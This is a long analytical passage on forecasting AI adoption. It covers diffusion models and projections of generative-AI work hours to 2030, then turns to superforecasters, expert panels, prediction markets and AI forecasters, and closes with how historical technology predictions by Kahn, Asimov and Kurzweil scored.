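A(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling where that share levels off. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, m is the date adoption reaches half of K, and e is the constant 2.718. Far below the ceiling, adoption grows by nearly the same percentage each year. The ratio of adopters to remaining potential adopters, A/(K − A), rises by the same factor in every period, so the curve is easy to project by hand.

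In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model that separates two reasons for adopting. In the form that Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn give in *The Bass Model*, the number of new adopters in period t is:

n(t) = [p + (q/M) × N(t − 1)] × [M − N(t − 1)]

M is the number of people who will ever adopt, and N(t − 1) is the number who had adopted by the end of the previous period, so the second bracket is the number who have yet to adopt. The first bracket is the chance that any one of them adopts in the current period. One part of that chance, p, is fixed and represents people who adopt regardless of what others do. It is called the coefficient of innovation. The other part grows with the share who have already adopted, and q, the coefficient of imitation, sets how strongly it depends on that share. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve.

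Lilien and colleagues illustrate the Bass model with a room temperature control unit, for which p is 0.1, q is 0.41 and M is 16 million. In the first year, 10% of the 16 million buy one, or 1.6 million people. In the second year, the chance that a remaining customer buys one rises to 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 14.1%, so about 2.0 million of the remaining 14.4 million do. In the third year, the chance is 19.3%, and about 2.4 million buy one.

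The Bass model describes past products well, but forecasting with it is much harder. *Diffusion of New Products* calls the model an empirical generalization, a pattern that has recurred for many products and services in many countries. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports average values from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q. New adoption peaks ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, where ln is the natural logarithm. The highest values of p and q put the peak at about 5 years and the lowest at about 17, a difference that would matter to someone planning for AI.

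Lilien and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate p and q. One is to fit the curve to actual sales. They recommend at least four observations for this, but note that by then the firm has already made its critical investments. The other is to borrow the values from a similar product. Borrowed values nearly always come from products that succeeded, because little is known about how sales of failed products develop, so forecasts made this way assume success. Base-rate forecasters therefore have a selection problem too, but they can correct for it fairly simply by multiplying the curve by the chance that the product succeeds.

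### Work hours with AI in 2030

The FRED Blog reports that people used generative AI in 4.1% of US work hours in about the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. These readings are seven quarters apart, and the last quarter of 2030 is 18 quarters after the later one.

A straight-line forecast adds the same amount each quarter. The share rose 2.2 points in seven quarters, or 0.314 points a quarter. At that rate, it would rise another 5.7 points over eighteen more quarters, to 12.0%.

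The share grew from 4.1% to 6.3% in seven quarters, a factor of 6.3/4.1 = 1.537. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each quarter, it will grow by a factor of 1.537^(18/7) = 3.02 over the next 18 quarters, reaching 6.3% × 3.02 = 19.0%. Counting to the last day of December 2030 instead of the middle of the quarter brings the projection closer to 20%.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of hours with AI to hours without it grows at a constant rate. That ratio rose from 4.1/95.9 = 0.0428 to 6.3/93.7 = 0.0672 in seven quarters, a factor of 1.573. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.573^(18/7) = 3.20 over the next 18 quarters and reach 0.215, or 0.215/1.215 = 17.7% of hours. That is close to the 18% that an expert panel has forecast for 2030, but the agreement depends on the ceiling and on which two readings go into the calculation.

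A logistic curve has three unknowns (K, r and m), and two readings can't determine all of them. Any ceiling above 6.3% gives a curve that passes exactly through both points. A ceiling of 25% gives 14% in 2030, and a ceiling of 10% gives 9%. The ceiling depends on how much work AI can be used for. Equitable Growth found that only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using AI, so a ceiling of 100% of hours looks high for the tools of 2026, though it may not be for the tools of 2030.

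A few more readings in the middle wouldn't help much to tell the three forecasts apart. For the third quarter of 2025, the straight line gives 5.4% and the logistic and constant-growth curves both give 5.2%, a difference too small for the survey to detect. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* has a newer reading of 5.3% for August 2026, a full point lower than in May. The share of workers using generative AI for their job also fell, from 45.2% to 40.5%.

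One survey is not enough to conclude that AI use is shrinking. The series has no seasonal adjustment, August is a holiday month, and the result can vary by chance with the sample of respondents. But replacing the May reading with the August one changes the projections more than switching curves does.

| Curve | Last quarter of 2030, using the May 2026 reading | Last quarter of 2030, using the August 2026 reading |
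|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12% | 8% |
| Logistic, ceiling 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Logistic, ceiling 25% | 14% | 9% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 18% | 9% |
| Constant percentage growth | 19% | 9% |

The date and level of the starting point are also uncertain. FRED Blog dates the rise in hours only to "roughly the same stretch" as the rise in users. One of the occupational series in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* begins in the fourth quarter of 2024, so the 4.1% may be from that quarter. If it is, the growth took six quarters instead of seven, and the projections from the May reading rise to 13% for the straight line, 21% for the logistic with a 100% ceiling and 23% for constant growth. At the time, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) estimated only that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all work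 hours.

Results for single occupations are even noisier. According to Bick and colleagues, the share of work hours that life, physical and social scientists spent using AI rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 10.1% in the second. Someone who extrapolated from the growth rate up to the first quarter of 2026 would have predicted that scientists would use AI for nearly all of their work within about a year.

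So past growth supports roughly 8% to 23% for the end of 2030, assuming that growth continues in a familiar way. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and a new kind of AI system that did whole jobs unattended might produce one. Such a system might also make "hours in which people use AI" a poor measure of adoption.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

The usual objection to base rates is that they depend on the choice of reference class. A sceptic can compare generative AI with 3D television, an enthusiast can compare it with the smartphone, and both can call the result a base rate. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes the underestimation of project times as an almost perfect case for the method. A person who is always late with reports has a long record of late reports to consult, but generative AI has no comparable record. Even for building projects,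 where the data are best, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues write in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies.

Generative AI's adoption is most often compared with that of the personal computer and the internet, and Bick, Blandin and Deming made these comparisons carefully. They copied the wording of their questions from the government survey that asked Americans about computers from 1984 onward. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, about 27% used generative AI for theirs. They concluded that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC.

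Outside work, generative AI had spread much faster than home computers, with 34% of adults using it compared with 5% for home computers in 1984. Counting all uses, 39% of adults used generative AI after two years, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and about 20% for the PC after three. Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason. A PC was expensive and the internet needed a modem and a subscription, while many AI tools are free. Equal adoption at work therefore doesn't imply equal benefits, because people will try a free tool that they wouldn't have paid much for.

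The comparison depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale, the PC took seven years to reach 25% of workers. The economists chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology's first mass-market product appeared. The comparison at work is now far more favourable to AI. On Harvard University's tracker, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took, though use at work had fallen back below that level by August 2026.

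The histories of the internet and the PC are useful for judging where growth in AI use might slow. By August 2026, 60.8% of working-age adults used generative AI for some purpose, up from 39.6% in late 2024. If that growth continued in a straight line, it would pass 100% in early 2030, which is impossible. The internet took about five years to go from 20% to 60% of the population and then two decades to reach 90%, or roughly 1.5 points a year. At that slower pace, generative AI would reach about 67% at the end of 2030. At the PC's average pace of 2.6 points a year, it would reach about 72%. These two forecasts of the share of adults who use AI at all are fairly close to each other and far below AI's recent trend.

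Base rates are much less help with work hours. The government survey asked people whether they used a computer at work but not for how long, so there is no PC curve to compare with the 4.1% and 6.3%.

Business software might be a better match for AI at work, since managers decide on much of it and it has to fit in with existing systems, but the evidence is thin. In a footnote, Bick and colleagues try to explain why the Census Bureau's early figure for firms, 5.4% in February 2024, was so far below their own figure for workers. They quote Aaron Levie, head of the cloud storage company Box, who recalls that in the early 2010s employees signed up for Box themselves and brought it into their companies, sometimes years before the IT department was involved. If AI is following the same path, official counts of firms will trail workers' use and then catch up. But this is one executive's memory of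 his own successful product, so it is a signal in the trend forecaster's sense and not a base rate.

Two technologies don't make much of a reference class either. Flyvbjerg had 172 roads, enough to say what share went over budget by a given amount. A forecaster who has only the PC and the internet, both of which succeeded, can't say how often a technology with a similar start later stalls. A forecaster can reasonably check whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. A new road usually doesn't, but a free product that reaches hundreds of millions of people in two years probably does, so comparing it with the PC and the internet is more accurately called an analogy.

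The best reply is to average the rates from several classes. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a trial of an AI check-in system will spread. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 5% of earlier kiosk trials spread, along with 15% of hospital software trials and 25% of retail automation trials. The average is 15%. If the true chance is 10%, the three rates miss by 5, 5 and 15 points, or 8.3 on average, while their average misses by only 5. If the true chance is 2%, the average misses by 13 points, the same as the three rates do on average. The error of an average can never be larger than the average of the errors, so combining is a safe choice unless the forecaster knows which class is best, in which case it's better to use that class alone.

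Combining reference classes doesn't remove a flaw they all share. An average of the PC, the internet and the smartphone, for example, includes only successes. Including technologies that failed to catch on matters more for a particular product, such as an AI kiosk, than for generative AI as a whole, which most working-age Americans already use. Wishful thinking can also influence the choice of classes and weights, and forecasters can reduce this by writing both down before looking up the rates.

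It also helps to report the spread between the classes. A clinic told only "15%" may budget for 15%, whereas "5% to 25%, depending on whether this is more like a kiosk or more like software" shows it what to find out next. Someone still has to judge which comparison fits better and how far the details of the case should move the estimate.

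## The case for superforecasters and expert panels

Some people are measurably better than others at choosing comparisons and adjusting for the details of a case. The best argument for relying on superforecasters is that researchers identified them by scoring their forecasts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began measuring the accuracy of experts' forecasts in the 1980s. According to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, he had noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what "expert" meant. He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and collected about 82,000 forecasts over two decades. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same.

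In Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the average expert did about as well as someone who gave all three possible answers equal chances. Simple rules, such as predicting no change or a continuation of the recent trend, did better. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a site for financial advisers, describes the experts as "easily beaten by monkeys throwing darts", which is too harsh, since they roughly matched random guessing. Experts who explained everything with one big idea, the type that conference organisers and journalists probably prefer, tended to do worse than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds. The more famous experts also tended to do worse.

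### The intelligence tournament

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-led teams submitted daily probabilities on questions such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. Most of the roughly 500 questions resolved within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers over the internet.

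The project also randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for common biases. According to *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the training improved accuracy by about 10% over the following year. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

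The project then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and those from people with good records. The combined forecasts beat the official control group, a simple average of other volunteers' forecasts, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams.

At the end of each year, the Good Judgment Project labelled the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. In the first year, this was 58 people out of about 2,800. If scores depended only on luck, about one of the 58 would have made the top 2% again the next year, but roughly 70% of superforecasters stayed there from one year to the next. This is strong evidence of skill, although the project had also put them in teams together, which would have helped them.

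*Superforecasting* also popularised the claim that these volunteers beat intelligence analysts who could read classified information. The volunteers did score better, but a later comparison by Seth Goldstein and colleagues suggests that much of the gap came from how each group combined its forecasts. When both groups used a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, they were about equally accurate, even though the volunteers had only public information.

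Accuracy depends on who makes the forecasts as well as how they are combined. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which drew on the same tournament, compared small crowds of elite forecasters with larger ordinary crowds. The small elite crowds were more accurate, while markets and team polls performed about equally well. The drawback is that finding the elite forecasters took thousands of people forecasting hundreds of questions.

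### Working through an adoption question

A superforecaster might replace the question "Will AI transform office work by 2030?", which can't be scored, with "Will people use generative AI in at least 15% of US work hours in the last quarter of 2030, according to the Real-Time Population Survey?" The forecaster would also want a rule for what happens if the survey ends or its wording changes, as the wording of the Census Bureau's survey did twice in a year.

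The next step is to find the base rate, which for work hours means past growth. That growth supports anything from 8% to 23%, and most of the fitted curves end under 15%. A starting probability of 20% seems fair, although counting curves is a crude way to estimate it.

The forecaster then considers the specifics. The tools are improving quickly, and employers have only started to fit them into their systems. But software that works unattended could do more of the work while people spend fewer hours using it. Suppose the forecaster thinks the first two considerations outweigh the third and raises the estimate to 30%.

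The forecaster turns to examples only at this stage. Suppose a large bank announces that its staff use AI in a third of their working hours. The forecaster should ask how likely such an announcement would be in each possible future. If the national share is heading above 15%, at least one large bank would almost certainly have announced this by now, say with 90% probability. If it isn't, one probably would have anyway, say with 70% probability, because there are many large banks and they like to announce such things. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which raises the forecast from 30% to 36%. Ten more such announcements would add little, since the forecaster already expected to hear about them.

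A new survey reading deserves a larger update. Suppose the share is 8% in May 2027, and the forecaster thinks a reading at least that high is three times as likely if the share will pass 15% in 2030 as if it won't. The forecast then rises from 36% to 62%. These ratios are all guesses, but writing them down lets a colleague dispute one of them, which is difficult with a general impression that AI is taking off.

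The last step is to combine several people's forecasts. Suppose five forecasters say 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 60%, for an average of 35%. The Good Judgment Project also pushed its averages away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. A common formula is:

extremized p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, 35% becomes 22%. The reasoning is that each forecaster knows something the others don't and is cautious because of what they are missing. If they pooled everything they knew, they would be more confident than any of them is alone. The adjustment works badly if all five have read the same article, because they have nothing extra to pool.

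| | Brier score if the share stays under 15% | Brier score if it reaches 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The five forecasters, on average | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Their plain average (35%) | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| The extremized average (22%) | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The plain average of a group's forecasts beats the typical forecaster whether or not the group is on the right side of 50%. Extremizing, which moves the average further from 50%, helps if the group is on the right side and hurts otherwise, so a group should do it only if its record shows that its averages have been too close to 50%.

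### A standing panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, has applied tournament methods to AI since June 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) want the panel to cut through the "anecdote and speculation" that they think dominate discussion of AI. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public to compare the three groups.

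Panellists get a new set of questions each month and give percentiles when the answer is a quantity. A panellist's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. On the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gave 18% as the 50th percentile and 9% as the 25th. Since 15% is two-thirds of the way from 9% to 18%, the typical expert seems to have put the chance of the share reaching 15% at nearly 60%, far above the 20% chance estimated from past growth.

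The usual score for a percentile forecast is the pinball loss. The penalty is the gap between forecast and outcome, multiplied by the percentile if the outcome is above the forecast and by 1 minus the percentile if it is below. If the share turned out to be 12%, the forecast of 9% at the 25th percentile would lose 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points, and the forecast of 18% at the 50th would lose 0.5 × 6 = 3. A panellist who had forecast 10% and 13% would lose only 0.5 on each. Panellists therefore lose points both for giving a wide range to be safe and for being confidently wrong.

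The experts also explain their answers, in 92 words on average. The anecdotes end up in these rationales, which seems like the right place for them. A panellist can still be impressed by a hospital's new chatbot, but has to say by how many percentage points it should change the forecast, and the institute can check that number later.

The 18% forecast was based on an outdated baseline, though. The institute showed panellists a current figure of 2%, from an early draft of the paper by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The economists later revised their estimate, and the institute now uses 4.1%. Panellists who multiplied the current figure expected a ninefold rise, which would take 4.1% to 37%. Those who estimated the share of work hours directly would have given the same answer whatever the baseline. The 18% doesn't show how many panellists reasoned each way.

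Murphy and colleagues chose prominent experts because policymakers are most likely to consult them. The panel is therefore a good guide to the advice governments will get, but Tetlock's first study found that more prominent experts tended to make worse forecasts. Superforecasters provide a useful check on the experts' forecasts. So far the two groups mostly agree, and where they differ, the experts expect somewhat more progress. The experts differ more among themselves than the two groups do from each other. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from this disagreement and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a single median shows neither.

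One LEAP result was misleading as first published. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. But the survey had asked what share of LEAP panellists would pick each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Readers pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One expert might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panellist picks "rapid", and a 77% chance that none will. Another might be certain that 23% of panellists will pick it. Both would answer 23%, though the second sees no chance that "rapid" will get the most votes.

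The institute changed its wording to describe the 23% as a share of panellists. The question is a reasonable way to settle something as vague as "rapid progress", but its results are easy to misquote. The work hours question doesn't have this problem because a published survey settles it.

### What a million crowd forecasts show

Few organisations can afford a panel like LEAP, but anyone can read the odds on a public forecasting site. In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a study in the journal PNAS of how well those odds match events. It covered 1,014,122 forecasts, spanning ten years and twelve subject areas, from four platforms: Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money; Manifold, which uses play money; and Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points.

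Overall, events that the crowd gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, and the same pattern held for higher probabilities. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, Tabarrok (2026) wrote that you "can't beat that". But in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) objects that calibration is a poor standard on its own. A sports market that gave one team a 100% chance in every game and was wrong 1% of the time would be slightly miscalibrated, but far more useful than one that gave every team a 50% chance.

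The forecasts in the study seem to carry information. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), they were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because the crowd got better at telling which events would happen.

According to the same report, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. The technology result matters most for AI adoption. A forecaster who sees a 40% market forecast for an AI milestone should probably lower it a little, though technology questions cover much more than adoption. One possible cause of the overestimates is that many technology questions are about whether a company will launch something by a certain date, and launches are often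 late.

A single correction might not work for all technology questions, however. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzes 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and finds that calibration depends on the subject, on how far off the event is, and on the combination of the two. The PNAS paper also seems more cautious than its preprint, *The knowability of the future*, which suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract leaves this out and draws attention to the biases.

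### AI forecasters

AI systems likely caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems and superforecasters on dataset questions, which are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and on market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

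The test for "indistinguishable" estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear by chance if the two forecasters were equally accurate. The estimate was 41% for Cassi's system and 14% to 16% for the others. Such a result can't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, and with few resolved questions the test could miss a real gap.

Good Judgment, which grew out of the tournament and sells superforecasters' work, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human scores date from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Teamwork and updating are part of what made them good. It also argued that some AI systems may be copying the market. The benchmark gives forecasters the current market price for market questions, and an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The institute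 accepts that its comparison with the 2024 scores gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Good Judgment preferred the tournaments on Metaculus, which bring in human professionals each season, and noted, correctly at the time, that the professionals had won all of them "by a large margin". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, lists the scores of a team of the best bots against the professionals. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

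| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that chance would produce one at least that large about 94% of the time. The best individual humans are still slightly ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Choosing forecasters carefully also matters for bots, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

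The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with top humans on social and political questions, but changed position a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) credits the models' speed. People often rely on judgement because looking up every relevant base rate would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week of that research in half an hour. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so has some stake in this, but tournament scores support the general point. If it's right, AI systems can now quickly do the slow part of the superforecasters' method, and a health ministry could get probabilities for hundreds of adoption questions instead of five.

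De Neufville adds that a probability is hard to use on its own. A ministry given a forecast of 35% also needs to know what keeps the probability from being higher and what would raise it.

### Where the record runs out

All of these scores come from questions whose answers could be checked. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many past forecasts made for ten or more years ahead were too vague to judge. Good forecasters can make a question about AI adoption more precise, but the precise version may leave out what people cared about, as when "at least 15% of work hours" doesn't cover whether the work got better.

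The questions also mostly covered short periods. Few in the intelligence tournament ran longer than a year, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean toward the shortest horizons. A government planning training courses or hospital buildings needs forecasts for 2035, and skill at predicting the next six months is encouraging but weak evidence of skill at predicting that far ahead.

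Tetlock and colleagues have considered which long-range questions would test forecasters fairly. Nobody could name the US president 25 years ahead, and it takes no skill to say that Ireland is unlikely to build nuclear weapons. *Long range subjective probability* suggests choosing questions between these extremes, about things that change slowly, such as national borders or countries' rankings by life expectancy. AI adoption is a reasonable candidate because surveys measure it regularly and its direction is fairly clear but its speed is uncertain. But it has changed faster than borders do, so people who are good at predicting slow change might do worse on it.

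Finally, skill at forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to technology. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, including AI, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That is a good result for superforecasters without specialist training, but it gives little reason to prefer them to specialists.

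Finding people who are unusually good at predicting adoption would take another tournament with hundreds of adoption questions. The Census Bureau's survey could supply the questions, since it reports AI use by state and industry every two weeks. A forecaster could build a scored record on them within a year or two, but only for short-range forecasts.

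## How past technology predictions scored

Researchers have assessed how good long-range technology forecasts are by grading ones made decades ago. Most of the old forecasts gave no probabilities and many gave no dates, so the graders had to settle questions that tournament organizers settle in advance, such as what counts as a hit.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently graded the list from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "Not Yet". A forecast counted as accurate if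 its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 were accurate by that standard.

The judges gave some of their highest ratings to the forecast of satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and some of their lowest to human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives in mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while the other eight fields in Albright's paper, including health, materials and aerospace, were each below about 50%. A likely reason is that computing was already getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow, which they lacked for human hibernation.

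"Pervasive business use of computers" was another of the four best-rated items. It is a forecast of adoption but includes no percentage, so a judge could have passed it whether 40% or 95% of firms used computers.

Kahn and Wiener said they would probably endorse 90% to 95% of the forecasts on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. He points to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That is a probability between 17% and 83%, so they must have given each item on the main list a probability above 83%.

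If the forecasters gave every item a 90% chance and 45% of them came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. Muehlhauser also considers a more generous reading, in which they meant something between 65% and 90%, but even at 65% the score is about 0.29.

This shows that the 1967 forecasters were overconfident. It is harder to say whether they were bad at picking innovations, because nobody at the time asked other experts how likely each item was. Some items are also too vague to grade. For instance, the panel had trouble agreeing on "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

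The futurist Andy Hines, whose team had scored about 67% in an earlier self-assessment, regraded the same 100 forecasts and tried to be strict. He found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% were close. He already knew the panel's result, so this isn't independent confirmation, but his grade is reassuringly similar to the panel's.

### Three science fiction writers

Kahn became famous partly for his forecasts. Checking only people famous for their forecasts can make the record look better than it is, because some of them are famous for having been right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, therefore chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and wanted to check the common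 reply that futurists are always wrong.

He hired a small firm, Arb Research, which spent about eight weeks searching 475 files that covered roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction and none of their fiction. Scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and Arb offered $5 for every mistake that readers found. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave each of these the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scores are therefore much better evidence of whether the predicted things happened than of when.

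Karnofsky looked only at predictions for 30 or more years ahead. Leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses, he found that Asimov got 23 of 52 right (44%), Clarke 129 of 277 (47%) and Heinlein 19 of 60 (32%). In his text, he describes Asimov's score as "about half" and Heinlein's as "closer to 35%".

Some past predictions were impressively accurate. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. In the same set of predictions, he expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that it would be conquered.

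Arb also graded how hard each prediction was, from 1 for something people already knew to 5 for "prescient, no trend to go off". Asimov got 10 of his 21 hard predictions right and Heinlein got one of 17. Clarke got 14 of 24, a better rate than for his predictions overall, which is odd if they really were harder. This could be chance, or it could be the wording of the scale, since people seldom call a failed prediction prescient.

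### Kurzweil's 86%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that technological progress keeps accelerating, has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Of 147 predictions, 115 supposedly came true and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded many futurists' predictions, checked the Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited to support the 86% figure. Luu found 59 predictions clear enough to rate and marked four of them (7%) correct.

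The gap is so large because many of the predictions describe a product that existed in some form but didn't work well or reach many people. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate in the early 2000s, and robotic legs that would let paraplegic people walk. Luu allows that prototypes may have existed but still marks these predictions wrong, which is surely the right way to score a forecast of adoption.

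Readers of the forum LessWrong graded the predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. They marked about as many of his predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

Luu objects to how people have used these grades because the published percentages for 2019 add up all the votes. Volunteers could skip any prediction, so predictions with more voters counted for more. Luu instead averaged the votes on each prediction, on a scale where 1 is true and 5 is false. By this measure, only 3 of the 105 predictions (about 3%) round to "true", whereas 12% of all votes were "true".

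Averaging the grades also affects the results. Four volunteers who say "true" and one who says "false" produce an average of 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Albright's panel used a similar scale and would have passed a forecast with that average. The 2009 grades are even less reliable because they come from eight people, only two of whom rated more than half of the 172 predictions.

### Why one critic says "fine" and another says "poor"

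Karnofsky thinks the three writers did about as well as a thoughtful person would at a random task. Luu thinks futurists have a poor record and Karnofsky keeps rounding in the direction that suits his argument. They disagree more about how to score the predictions than about the facts.

Luu refuses to grade a statement that something "may" happen, because no outcome could prove it wrong. Arb marked one such prediction right, a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Leaving out statements like this removes hits but no misses. Arb itself noted that the predictions were usually very vague, and that almost none specified which technology would pass which measurement by which year.

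Karnofsky sets near misses aside, whereas Luu counts them as misses. How much this matters depends on the forecaster. Luu graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and scored them 4.5 out of 9 as written. With credit for getting the general direction right, they score 7 or 8.

| Forecasts | Judge | Number | Years ahead | Strict count | Lenient count |
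|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | Albright's panel | 100 | 33 | 45% | – |
| Kahn and Wiener | Hines | 100 | 33 | 49% | 74% |
| Asimov | Arb Research | 66 | 30 or more | 35% | 44% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | 325 | 30 or more | 40% | 47% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | 67 | 30 or more | 28% | 32% |
| Kurzweil on 2019 | Volunteers | 105 | 20 | 3% | about a quarter |
| Kurzweil, Wikipedia list | Luu | 59 | varied | 7% | – |
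| Kurzweil | Kurzweil | 147 | varied | 78% | 86% |
| Yegge | Luu | 9 | mostly 5 to 10 | 50% | 78% to 89% |

The strict count for the three writers treats every prediction in Arb's "ambiguous or near miss" group as wrong. This is a little harsher than Luu's rule, which excludes truly ambiguous predictions, so Asimov's score under Luu's rule would be between 35% and 44% before any vague hits were removed.

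Neither critic can say how many predictions would have come true by chance alone. Karnofsky admits he has no numerical benchmark and judges by how surprising the predictions look. Of Asimov's 52 clear predictions, 23 came true. That is remarkable if well-informed people in 1964 would have given each a 10% chance, which implies about five successes, but poor if they would have given each a 60% chance, which implies about 31. Nobody wrote those chances down at the time, and people who know how things turned out are bad at reconstructing them.

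A hit rate can make almost any forecaster look good if it doesn't account for how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 of his 23 public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. Luu admires this, but points out that the method can never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. According to Luu, Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly similarly safe, such as the forecast that no giant economic collapse would stop growth. Kurzweil's bold predictions earn no credit for boldness because they didn't come true.

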